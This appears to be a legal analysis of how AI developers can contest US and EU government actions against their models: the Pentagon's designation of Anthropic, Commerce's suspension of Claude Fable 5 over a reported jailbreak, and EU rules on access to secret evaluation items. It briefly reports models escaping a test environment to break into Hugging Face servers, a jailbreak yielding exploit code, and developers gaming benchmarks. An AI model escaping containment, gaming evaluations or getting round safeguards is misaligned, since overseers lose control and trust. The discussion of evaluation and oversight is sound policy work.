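Section 4713 normally requires an agency to notify a supplier and let it respond before excluding it. The agency may delay these steps for an urgent national-security reason, but must then give notice as soon as practicable. Hegseth used this exception, and Anthropic argued that he had no good reason to.

The D.C. Circuit majority held that any error was harmless. Bot Mutiny recounts that the Department sent Anthropic a further notice with its supporting materials on 19 March. Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. Because that reply had failed, the company could not show that an earlier chance to respond would have helped. The majority also rejected the constitutional claim because it thought the Department had given prompt notice and a fair opportunity to respond.

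*Royal Brush* did not require such a showing. But in that case Customs had never let the importer use the withheld evidence in the agency's proceeding, whereas Anthropic received the Department's materials and answered them.

But a hearing after the decision may be less useful than one before it. Hegseth was reconsidering his own decision, which he had publicly called final three months earlier. Federal agencies had also begun removing Claude within hours of the February announcements. The Federal Reserve uses separate reviewers and normally answers a bank before the bank's new requirement takes effect. An AI developer who gets a hearing only after an agency has suspended its model should at least ask for a reviewer who took no part in the suspension.

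Anthropic also complained to the court that the government should have told it the outcome of its request sooner (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

### The dissent and the rehearing petition

Henderson, who had written the *Ralls* opinion, dissented over the meaning of "manipulate" in the statute. The statute lists sabotage, maliciously introducing unwanted functions and extracting data before it adds "or otherwise manipulate". She concluded from the surrounding words that "manipulate" means something deliberately subversive and deceptive. According to the excerpts in Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026), she compared the majority's broader meaning to manipulating a doorknob by turning it.

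On her reading, openly refusing to allow certain uses is not a supply-chain risk. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or face the same designation. The majority's reading could also affect safety testing. If restricting what a model will do counts as manipulation, a developer that trains its model to refuse hacking requests may improve the model's safety test score but also give an agency a reason to exclude the developer. Katsas answered that the President and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance the danger of an overly restricted military AI against that of an unrestricted one.

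On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also argued that the Secretary had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicted with earlier rulings, including Lin's.

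Some legal commentators supported or expected a rehearing. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

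### Whether the government used secret evidence

Nothing public suggests that the government used classified evidence against Anthropic in either case. In California, Lin described Michael's memorandum as "the entirety of the government's rationale", and her opinion discusses its contents openly. In the D.C. Circuit, section 1327 would have let the government send classified material to the judges alone, but the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists no filing labelled classified, sealed or ex parte. A public docket may not show every secret filing, but Anthropic knew about and could answer every reason in the majority's summary of its decision.

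Neither designation rested on a test score. The Department and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before the military uses it, and Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests. The government could have cited the results if they had revealed hidden biases or unreliable behaviour. But according to the Northern District of California, the government did not discuss the testing in its record or explain why testing would fail to catch the problems Michael feared. The designation was also separate from the suspension of the company's Claude Fable 5 model.

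The cases therefore did not settle whether an AI developer or its lawyer may see a classified test. They do show how much a company's ability to respond depends on the government making its allegations openly. Anthropic could rebut Michael's technical claim about backdoors because its engineers knew how the company delivers its models. If the government had put the claim in a classified filing under section 1327, the judges would have read it without that rebuttal unless Anthropic had guessed the claim was there.

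## The classified US cyber benchmark and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

A classified test result would be much harder for a developer to answer than the Pentagon's open allegations were for Anthropic. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to build a classified benchmark, or standard test, of how well AI models can hack. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. Agencies had until August to finish the benchmark, so the Commerce Department's order was based on other evidence. Anthropic said the government had described that evidence to it only orally.

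### What the executive order requires

Section 3 of Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop the benchmark and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic-intelligence agency, decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

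The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

1. ask the government whether a model it is developing is a covered frontier model;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
3. work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

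Designation has little legal effect. The order attaches no penalty to it, and section 3(c) bars the use of section 3 to create a mandatory licence or permit. A developer can keep its model out of the process, or release a covered model without waiting. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that this could leave gaps if major developers don't take part, and that those who do may face more probing questions about how they built their models. But the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and Commerce soon used one of them.

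The order provides no appeal against a designation, and under Section 5(c) it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer therefore cannot sue under the order to see its score or the tasks. It can ask the NSA to reconsider, but the order does not require the NSA to reply.

A constitutional challenge to the designation alone would also be difficult, because a designation with no legal effect might not deprive the developer of liberty or property. The developer's case would be stronger if an agency later cited the designation to justify a ban, because the benchmark would then be evidence for an order that costs the developer sales.

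Even when officials are willing to share a classified assessment, they can normally show it only to people with security clearances. A large developer that works with intelligence agencies may already employ such people, but a start-up may have to wait months for someone to be cleared before it can learn why its model crossed the threshold.

### The framework and the lawsuit for its release

The White House completed the voluntary framework by its August deadline and kept it private. On 4 August, staff went through it with selected companies, including Nvidia, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Uninvited companies did not learn its contents. An unnamed official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but told reporters this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

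Most of what the public knows comes from press reports summarised in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). The framework reportedly covers closed models (those that developers do not let others download) with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security. It does not clearly define either part of that test. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's employees face restrictions on using it. If that is right, engineers may be unable to rerun a disputed task on their own model when they most need to.

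On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records, with some exceptions. It sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) says the group wants the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the criteria for granting access to models, but not the classified benchmark or the thresholds.

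The case began promisingly. The government struck an agreement with the group in September and released 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that almost nobody knew what was in the framework. On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the remaining 30 records. It gave the group an index, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which lists:

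- the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order, which the government identified as its record of the legal authority for the framework;
- 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release.

The last group dates from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were already choosing who got early access while the public could not see the rules.

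The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for national-security information, which covers only properly classified material. That is hard to reconcile with the August remark that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified some or all of it later, which the rules allow under certain conditions. The government should normally release any passages that aren't sensitive, but it said it could not separate any part. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of early November.

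Protect Democracy sued as a member of the public, whereas a developer contesting a decision about its own model would rely on due process. But classifying the framework would also hurt the developer, because officials could argue that the right to unclassified evidence recognized in *Ralls* doesn't cover even the rules of the review.

### The suspension by date

Anthropic's two models shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. The main dates, mostly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), were:

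| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | Commerce restricts access by foreign nationals; Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes Commerce's letter |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, a customer, sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce allows certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
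| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 worldwide |

News reports differ on whether the suspension lasted 18 or 19 days. The government's controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. Users were without Fable 5 for 19 days because Anthropic did not restore access until 1 July.

Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce has often used such letters to block sales of chip technology to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Anthropic needed a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, even one living in the United States or working for the company. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy. Anthropic could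 not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off.

### What Anthropic knew and how it answered

That day, Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a possible jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration and reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order, so it had to infer what the government's concern was.

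In the published letter, Commerce cited a rule about foreign military-intelligence uses but did not explain which of those uses the models made possible, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out. Anthropic later identified the report as the work of Amazon researchers. They had got Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

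Anthropic objected that these vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It said its own staff, outside firms and the US and British governments had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The company argued that developers could hardly release anything if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

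Most of the government's side came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports his account. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, which he described as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to him, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when the company refused. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic did not mention such a request and called the order a misunderstanding.

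Anthropic tested part of this disagreement by giving the vulnerabilities in the report to other models. Several less capable models could identify them too, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the code for exploiting the single flaw. These results are good evidence against the claim that the report revealed an exceptional danger. They are weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because a method that exposed a few simple flaws in one report might have exposed more serious ones with further effort. Anthropic said the method gave access only to routine defensive work, but the public has no government analysis to compare with this.

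Anthropic could run this comparison because it had the report. If Commerce had relied on classified NSA tasks, the company could not have tested rival models on them and would have lost its best argument. An evaluator that withholds its tasks could run older and competing models on them and tell the developer how they scored. A result that looks alarming may be less so if a model already on sale does equally well.

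### How the order ended

Commerce Secretary Lutnick eased the order after two weeks of talks. In a letter dated 26 June, he wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress", Fortune (2026) reported. The change restored access to Mythos 5 for selected American organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees, but left Fable 5 suspended.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that spots and blocks dangerous requests. The company said the classifier stopped the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Researchers from CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, an earlier test might have prevented or narrowed the suspension.

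Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. The law firm Steptoe described such commitments as conditions of Fable 5's return. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

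The word "approve" is odd, since an executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement four weeks earlier. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) was calling the arrangements a de facto licensing system. A developer may legally decline the voluntary review, but it now knows that Commerce can stop its sales in an evening.

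### Review under export-control law

The Administrative Procedure Act sets procedures for most federal agencies and lets courts overturn decisions that are arbitrary or lack support in the evidence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of the Commerce Department's work under that law from both the procedures and the right to judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821). A developer therefore cannot win simply by showing that the evidence against its model was poor.

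It still has several ways to respond:

| Route | Who decides | What the developer may see | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apply for a licence | Commerce, with other departments | Reasons for a planned refusal, as far as security allows | Asks for permission without overturning the order |
| Appeal within Commerce | An under secretary | No guaranteed access to the evidence | The order normally stays in force |
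| Claim that Commerce exceeded its powers | Federal court | Little is needed for a purely legal argument | The violation must be clear |
| Make a constitutional claim | Federal court | Unclassified evidence | Classified evidence can go to the judge alone |
| Defend a penalty case | Administrative law judge | Possibly a summary, or access for a cleared lawyer | Available only after Commerce alleges a violation |

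Commerce's rules give a company 45 days to appeal to the under secretary who runs the department's export-control bureau. The under secretary can hold an informal hearing and suspend the order, but doesn't have to do either. This appeal would have been awkward for Anthropic, because the under secretary works for Lutnick, who had signed the letter.

A court can still consider whether Commerce exceeded its powers, but the standard is demanding. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese company challenged Commerce's decision to restrict exports to it over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit held that the company could not use the Administrative Procedure Act and instead had to show that Commerce had violated a clear and mandatory limit on its authority. The court thought the company was unlikely to show this.

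This standard matters because the legal basis for the Fable order was doubtful but not plainly absent. Commerce relied partly on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Using that power meant treating remote use of a model as an export, but Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not one, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought Commerce lacked that power.

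Rozenshtein, however, found the government's theory plausible. Controlled "technology" includes information needed to develop or use certain products, and a model's answers might contain such information. The government could also argue that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by training their own model on its answers. An ordinary court reviewing the question afresh might well reject these arguments, but under the *Esquel* standard the government may need only to show that the question is open. The developer can at least contest the theory without seeing any secret evidence.

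Constitutional claims survive the exemption, since the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must speak clearly to rule them out. A developer could bring a due-process claim under *Ralls*. The government would probably answer that nobody has a constitutional right to export, and that a real emergency allows it to act first and hold a hearing later. Anthropic could have replied to the first point that the order in practice also ended its sales to Americans. It could also have claimed retaliation for its public criticism of the administration, a claim on which it later won in California.

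If the evidence is classified, the developer may not see it even in court. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a related statute that supported US export controls for many years, expressly lets the government submit classified information to a reviewing court in camera and ex parte, meaning privately and without the other side. This provision does not itself create a right to judicial review. In a case under the 2018 Act, judges would probably accept classified evidence in the same way, and the result would resemble section 1327, the rule for excluded suppliers.

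A company accused of breaking an export order may have better access to evidence than one that obeys. Commerce's rules for penalty cases let the administrative law judge order an unclassified summary of sensitive documents when the company would otherwise suffer prejudice. If the summary is inadequate, the judge can let the parties arrange access for the company's lawyer, for example through a security clearance or a protective order. Currently, a developer would have to break the order to get this fairer procedure, risking large fines and possibly prison for its executives. Commerce could offer the same arrangements in ordinary appeals.

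No court ruled on the Fable order, so the next developer to receive such a letter has no judgment to cite. Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, which was probably sensible for a company losing revenue every day and may have been faster than any of the formal routes.

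### The argument over secrecy

The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark, but the usual reasons for keeping hacking tasks secret apply. Attackers could use the tasks, and developers could train models to fail them. Publishing the exact threshold would also help a developer avoid designation by aiming for a score just below it.

These reasons apply much less to the framework. A developer that learns how to request a review, who decides and how to report a mistake gains no hacking tasks to train on. The government separately justifies withholding the trusted partners' names by saying they come from confidential customer lists. Foreign spies might also use the names to decide whom to target for early access to a model. These concerns could justify blacking out the names, but hardly the criteria for choosing the partners.

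The secrecy also affects companies unequally. Those at the August briefings can prepare their models and staff for a 30-day review, while a new competitor has to guess what it will involve. Protect Democracy argues that excluded companies cannot find out why, and that outsiders cannot check for favouritism. This does not show that the administration has favoured anyone, and officials could reasonably start with the few companies likely to build covered models. But they could have reduced the advantage by giving the framework to any developer that asked.

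In July, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during internal testing and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two outside groups published detailed analyses within about six weeks. Protect Democracy contrasts this with the government's silence, which leaves independent evaluators unable to tell whether the federal review looks for such behaviour. The comparison is limited because describing a past failure reveals less than disclosing a test still in use, but officials could name the kinds of behaviour they test for without releasing any test tasks.

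Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce identify the technical features that worry it and publish an export control covering every model that has them. Developers could then judge before release whether they needed a licence. But Commerce would have to describe the features broadly to avoid giving developers a score to aim just below, and some developers would then be unsure whether the control covered their models.

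## The EU's rules for contesting the Commission's findings on AI models

When the US Commerce Department suspended Fable 5, Anthropic had to infer the government's concerns from a demonstration and a report. The European Union has written rules for such disputes. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine an AI developer only after sending it preliminary findings and letting it reply. The developer can then see part of the evidence, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see much more. But the rules don't make clear whether anyone on the developer's side can see secret test items.

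The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and does so through its AI Office. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission tests models and how a developer can defend itself. The Commission invited comments on a draft in March and April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The final version took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

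### How the Commission tests a model

Under the Act's article on evaluations, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can test a model on two grounds. It can check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the information it has requested is not enough. It can also investigate a systemic risk, roughly a large-scale danger from one of the most capable models. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such an investigation by sending the AI Office an alert.

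Under Article 2 of the regulation, the Commission must specify what access it wants and by when. It can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the model's source code, its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the computers it runs on. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of its activity, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential.

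This partly solves the problem that a developer running its own model can record every test question. The developer now has a legal duty not to record them, though the Commission may find it hard to check whether it complies. If the Commission obtains the weights and runs the model itself, it does not have to rely on the developer.

But a developer without logs has no evidence of its own about which version of the model answered, what instructions it received or whether some requests timed out. The regulation does not expressly require the Commission to keep a full record either. The Act's confidentiality article, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, requires authorities to delete the data they collect once they no longer need it. Before testing starts, the developer should therefore ask the Commission to keep the transcripts, settings and item results until any court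 case is over. The developer should also keep an exact copy of the model.

### Objecting to an expert

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the test. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or by public procurement, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Under Article 3, it must consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with an AI company. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the developer, or with any other model provider, over at least the previous 12 months. These connections do not automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably unavoidable because many of the best testers have worked for developers.

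A developer can send the Commission reasoned objections to an expert. If the objections "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria, the Commission may dismiss the expert but does not have to. The regulation also sets no deadline for the Commission to name the expert, so a developer might learn who tested its model only after the test.

The scientific panel's two roles could give a developer a good objection. The panel can issue an alert about a model, and the Commission can then appoint a panel member to test it. A member who argued for the alert may find it hard to conclude that the model is safe.

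### Replying to preliminary findings

*Article 101* of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it shows that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A bad test score is not in itself an infringement, so the Commission would more likely use it as evidence that a developer had failed to meet this requirement. The developer could dispute the score, or argue that it had assessed the risk properly even if the score is right.

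Article 7 gives the developer at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. This page limit is fairly generous, since each page can hold up to 4,700 characters, for a total of 235,000, about the length of a short book. Annexes of evidence, which could include an expert's recalculation of the score, do not count toward the limit.

The 21-day deadline is a bigger problem. The developer has to hire an expert, give the Commission the expert's name and wait for it to set the terms of access. The expert then has to read the items and transcripts, rerun the scoring script and write a report. The regulation does not tie the 21 days to the date the expert first sees the evidence, so a delay in granting access could use up much of the time. The developer can ask for an extension before the deadline, and should ask for at least 21 days from the date of access.

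The regulation provides only for a written reply. In EU competition cases, a company can also ask for an oral hearing, and a hearing officer who is independent of the investigating department helps settle disputes over access to evidence. The AI rules don't provide for such an officer, so a developer that thinks the Commission is withholding too much has to complain to the Commission itself.

### Orders to withdraw a model

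The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains, and this may worry the developer more than a fine. In urgent cases, Article 5 of the regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market for an apparent infringement before it opens proceedings. The regulation gives the developer no right to see the file until it receives preliminary findings, so it could lose its European sales first.

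The regulation's rules on access apply only to proceedings that may end in a fine. For other orders, the Act refers to an older law on product safety, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows. Under that law, an authority must state its exact grounds and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond or, in urgent cases, hear it afterwards. The older law does not describe how outside experts might read confidential evidence.

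A developer ordered to withdraw its model could still rely on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone a right of access to their file, subject to legitimate confidentiality. But it would have to argue how that right applies in practice. If it defied the order, the Commission could start proceedings to fine it, and the detailed rules would then apply, so the developer could get better access to the evidence by disobeying, as in US export law.

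### Who can read the file

Article 8 treats the developer and its outside advisers differently:

| Material | The developer | Its named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents the Commission cites in its findings | Redacted versions | Normally full versions |
| Other documents on the file | Usually no | Normally full versions |
| The Commission's internal documents | No | No |
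| Secret test items | At most a redacted version | Unclear |

The outside advisers must accept the Commission's terms of disclosure, which work much like an American protective order. The developer gives their names in advance. The advisers can use the documents only in this case and in related proceedings under the Act, and cannot discuss them with anyone who has not signed the terms. An expert who finds a scoring error therefore could not warn another developer that had failed the same test.

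The advisers cannot be employees of the developer when the Commission sets the terms, but they can join it later. If an adviser joins the developer or another company in the same markets during the investigation or within three years after it ends, the adviser and the developer must promptly tell the Commission. The adviser must also confirm that they no longer have access to the documents and will continue to keep them secret.

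This may be adequate for an economist who has read a rival's prices, but a technical expert could read several hundred test items and join the developer's training team a month later. The Commission could ask experts to agree not to train models for a year or two, and a developer that wants quick access could propose this restriction itself.

The Commission can require advisers to read some or all of the documents only on its premises. It sometimes does this in competition cases by setting up a data room. A company's outside economists analyse other firms' confidential data there on computers without an internet connection, and officials check their report before it leaves the room. A data room for an AI test would need the scoring script and, ideally, a working copy of the model, so that the expert could rerun disputed items.

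### Widening and narrowing access

Suppose the expert finds an ambiguous instruction and wants to ask the developer's engineers how the model usually interprets it. The outside advisers have one week from first getting access to ask the Commission for a non-confidential version of a document the developer has not received, or for permission to admit more outside advisers. The Commission may agree only in exceptional cases, when the extra access is "indispensable" to the developer's right to be heard.

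A week is very short, because an expert with thousands of pages of transcripts may not find the ambiguous instruction until the second week. The advisers could make an early request covering each type of task in the test and say they will narrow it later. The Commission can also require whoever supplied a document to describe each redacted passage briefly, which could give the developer something like a British gist.

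In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside advisers if the likely harm to the party that submitted it outweighs the document's importance to the defence. It can also give the advisers redacted documents instead of full ones to avoid "a disproportionate delay or administrative burden".

This second power fits an AI test poorly because officials would have to remove the test content from every transcript. That would probably take longer than letting an expert read the originals in a locked room.

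### Whether secret test items are in the file

Article 8(5) excludes the "confidential information, correspondence, and internal documents" of the Commission, the scientific panel and several other public bodies. However, under the same provision, the Commission may still disclose and use information it needs to prove an infringement. Much of this wording comes from the EU's main competition regulation, adopted in December 2002. Its drafters had no reason to consider evidence that loses its value once the company under investigation has seen it.

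The Commission could make a reasonable case for withholding test items. Its staff wrote them, keep them secret and do not share them outside the Commission, so they are internal and confidential in the ordinary sense of those words. Article 78 of the Act also protects confidentiality for the sake of effective investigations and audits, and a leaked test cannot be used to investigate the next model. The Commission is allowed, but not required, to disclose what is necessary to prove an infringement. On this reading, it could decide that disclosing the score, the method and a description of the tasks is enough, and withhold the items themselves.

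The developer could answer that in EU competition practice, an internal document is something like a draft or a memo in which officials discuss a case. Under its 2005 notice on access to the file, the Commission can withhold such documents because they are not evidence and it cannot rely on them. A test item that contributed to a score, however, is part of the evidence. The notice also gives access to the results and methodology of studies the Commission ordered for a case, though it allows precautions to protect intellectual property.

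The phrase "confidential information" cannot cover everything confidential either, because Article 8 exists largely to let outside advisers read confidential documents. The drafters would also have had little reason to admit technical experts if they had wanted to keep technical evidence from everyone on the developer's side.

The developer's best precedent is a merger case. In 2013, the Commission blocked the delivery company UPS from buying its rival TNT, relying partly on a statistical model of how the merger would affect prices. The Commission had discussed earlier versions with UPS but did not show UPS the final one, which differed in ways that mattered. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in 2019 that this had violated UPS's rights. UPS had to prove only that it could have defended itself better, not that the decision would have been different. The model was not an internal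 document just because the Commission had built it.

I think the developer has the better argument on items that contributed to the score. Those items are evidence, and Article 8 already offers a way to show them to a few outsiders without giving them to the company. The developer would have a much weaker claim to items the Commission wrote but did not use, or to officials' emails about where to set the threshold. A court might also let the Commission withhold some hazardous items, provided it drops them from the score.

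### Items that a contractor owns

The Commission may buy test items from a private firm or university. If the contractor supplies them for the case, they are harder to describe as the Commission's internal documents. The contractor can claim them as trade secrets, which would keep them from the developer, but the outside advisers could normally still read them. Under Article 9, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for the proceedings agrees that the Commission may give access to them under Article 8. A contractor might reply that it sold the items earlier, as part of a general collection, and never agreed to their use in a particular case.

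The power to withhold documents in exceptional circumstances also suits a contractor's items better than the Commission's own, because it concerns harm to "the party that submitted the documents", and the Commission does not submit documents to itself. The Commission therefore has an explicit way to balance a contractor's secrecy against the developer's defence, but none for items it wrote itself. This may lead it to insist more strongly that its own items are internal.

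A contractor could also keep the test items on its own computers and report only the results. The Commission might then argue that the items were never on its file. This argument should fail, because the contractor tests on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission could otherwise avoid disclosure by hiring a contractor. But a court could take years to reject it. The Commission can prevent the dispute by including in the contract a right of access for the developer's experts, although some owners of valuable tests may then refuse to take part.

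### The Digital Markets Act and its companion

The Commission modelled Article 8 on rules it had adopted in 2023 for two laws on technology companies. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/814* (2023) sets out the procedure for the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the market power of the largest platforms. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1201* (2023) does the same for the Digital Services Act (DSA), which deals mainly with harmful and illegal content. All three sets of rules have almost identical terms for outside advisers.

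| | DMA | DSA | AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated approach to full access for outside advisers | They should receive it, with exceptions | Commission decides case by case | Commission decides case by case |
| Minimum time to reply | 14 days | 14 days | 21 days |
| Permission to exceed the page limit | Yes, for especially complex issues | Yes, for especially complex issues | Not mentioned |
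| Duty in the procedural rules to announce that proceedings have opened | Yes | No | No |

The AI rules are closer to the DSA's, which also let the Commission provide redacted documents to avoid delay. But the DSA rules exclude less from the file. They exclude the internal documents of the Commission and national authorities, while other sensitive documents only "may" receive similar protection. The AI rules also exclude confidential information and correspondence outright, and extend the exclusion to the scientific panel. A developer might want the panel's correspondence if a panel member had helped test its model.

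The two sets of rules also differ on experts' independence. Under the DSA, the Commission looks back 24 months, but only at contracts with the company under investigation. The AI rules have a shorter minimum look-back period but cover contracts with any model provider, which helps a developer that suspects an expert of favouring a competitor.

Experience under the DMA offers little guidance on secret tests. In April 2025, the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. It fined Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying for a service and accepting personalised advertising. Both companies challenged the decisions in court. The central evidence was their own terms and products, which they could already examine, so the cases were mainly about what the law required.

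### Challenging a decision in court

A developer can challenge the Commission's final decision in the General Court, the EU court that first hears most cases brought by companies. The developer normally has two months to file, and either side can appeal the court's ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. All the Commission's decisions under the Act are subject to judicial review, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

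The developer usually cannot sue over preliminary findings or a refusal to show it a document. It has to wait for the final decision and then argue that the refusal made the procedure unfair. By contrast, the Commission must give a contractor at least a week's notice before disclosing material over its objection, and EU case law lets the owner of a business secret go to court before the disclosure happens.

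If the Commission relied on an incriminating document without disclosing it, the court generally ignores that document and asks whether the remaining evidence supports the decision. A fine based mainly on a secret test would probably be overturned, but one also based on the developer's own emails might be upheld. The company has less to prove if the undisclosed document could have helped its defence, because it only has to show that it could have used the document. Transcripts that reveal a scoring error would meet this standard, though the developer would first have to learn that they exist.

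### Secret evidence in the General Court

The General Court's rules distinguish ordinary confidential information from material that affects security. When the court orders a party to produce something confidential, it first examines the material without showing it to the other side, then weighs confidentiality against the other side's right to respond. It can disclose the material subject to specific undertakings, or order a non-confidential version or a summary of its essential content. Test items that the Commission keeps secret only to prevent contamination would count as ordinary confidential information, so the court could let the developer's expert read them if the expert promised not to share them.

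The rules are stricter for material whose disclosure could harm the security of the EU or a member state, such as a hacking task that contains a working attack. If disclosure would be too dangerous and the material is essential to the case, the court can base its judgment on evidence that one side has never seen. It must rely on that evidence only as far as strictly necessary, and take into account that the side that has not seen it could not respond. The court's rules do not provide for a special advocate. The judges can appoint their own expert but seldom do, though it would be sensible if they had to decide whether a program had graded a hacking task correctly.

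Two judgments from 2013 limit secrecy. *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* concerned a French-Algerian dual national whom Britain had refused to readmit on security grounds. A British tribunal had rejected his appeal in a largely secret judgment. The Court of Justice held that he must in any event learn "the essence of the grounds" for the decision. The government could withhold the evidence itself if disclosure would directly and specifically harm national security, but a judge had to check that claim independently.

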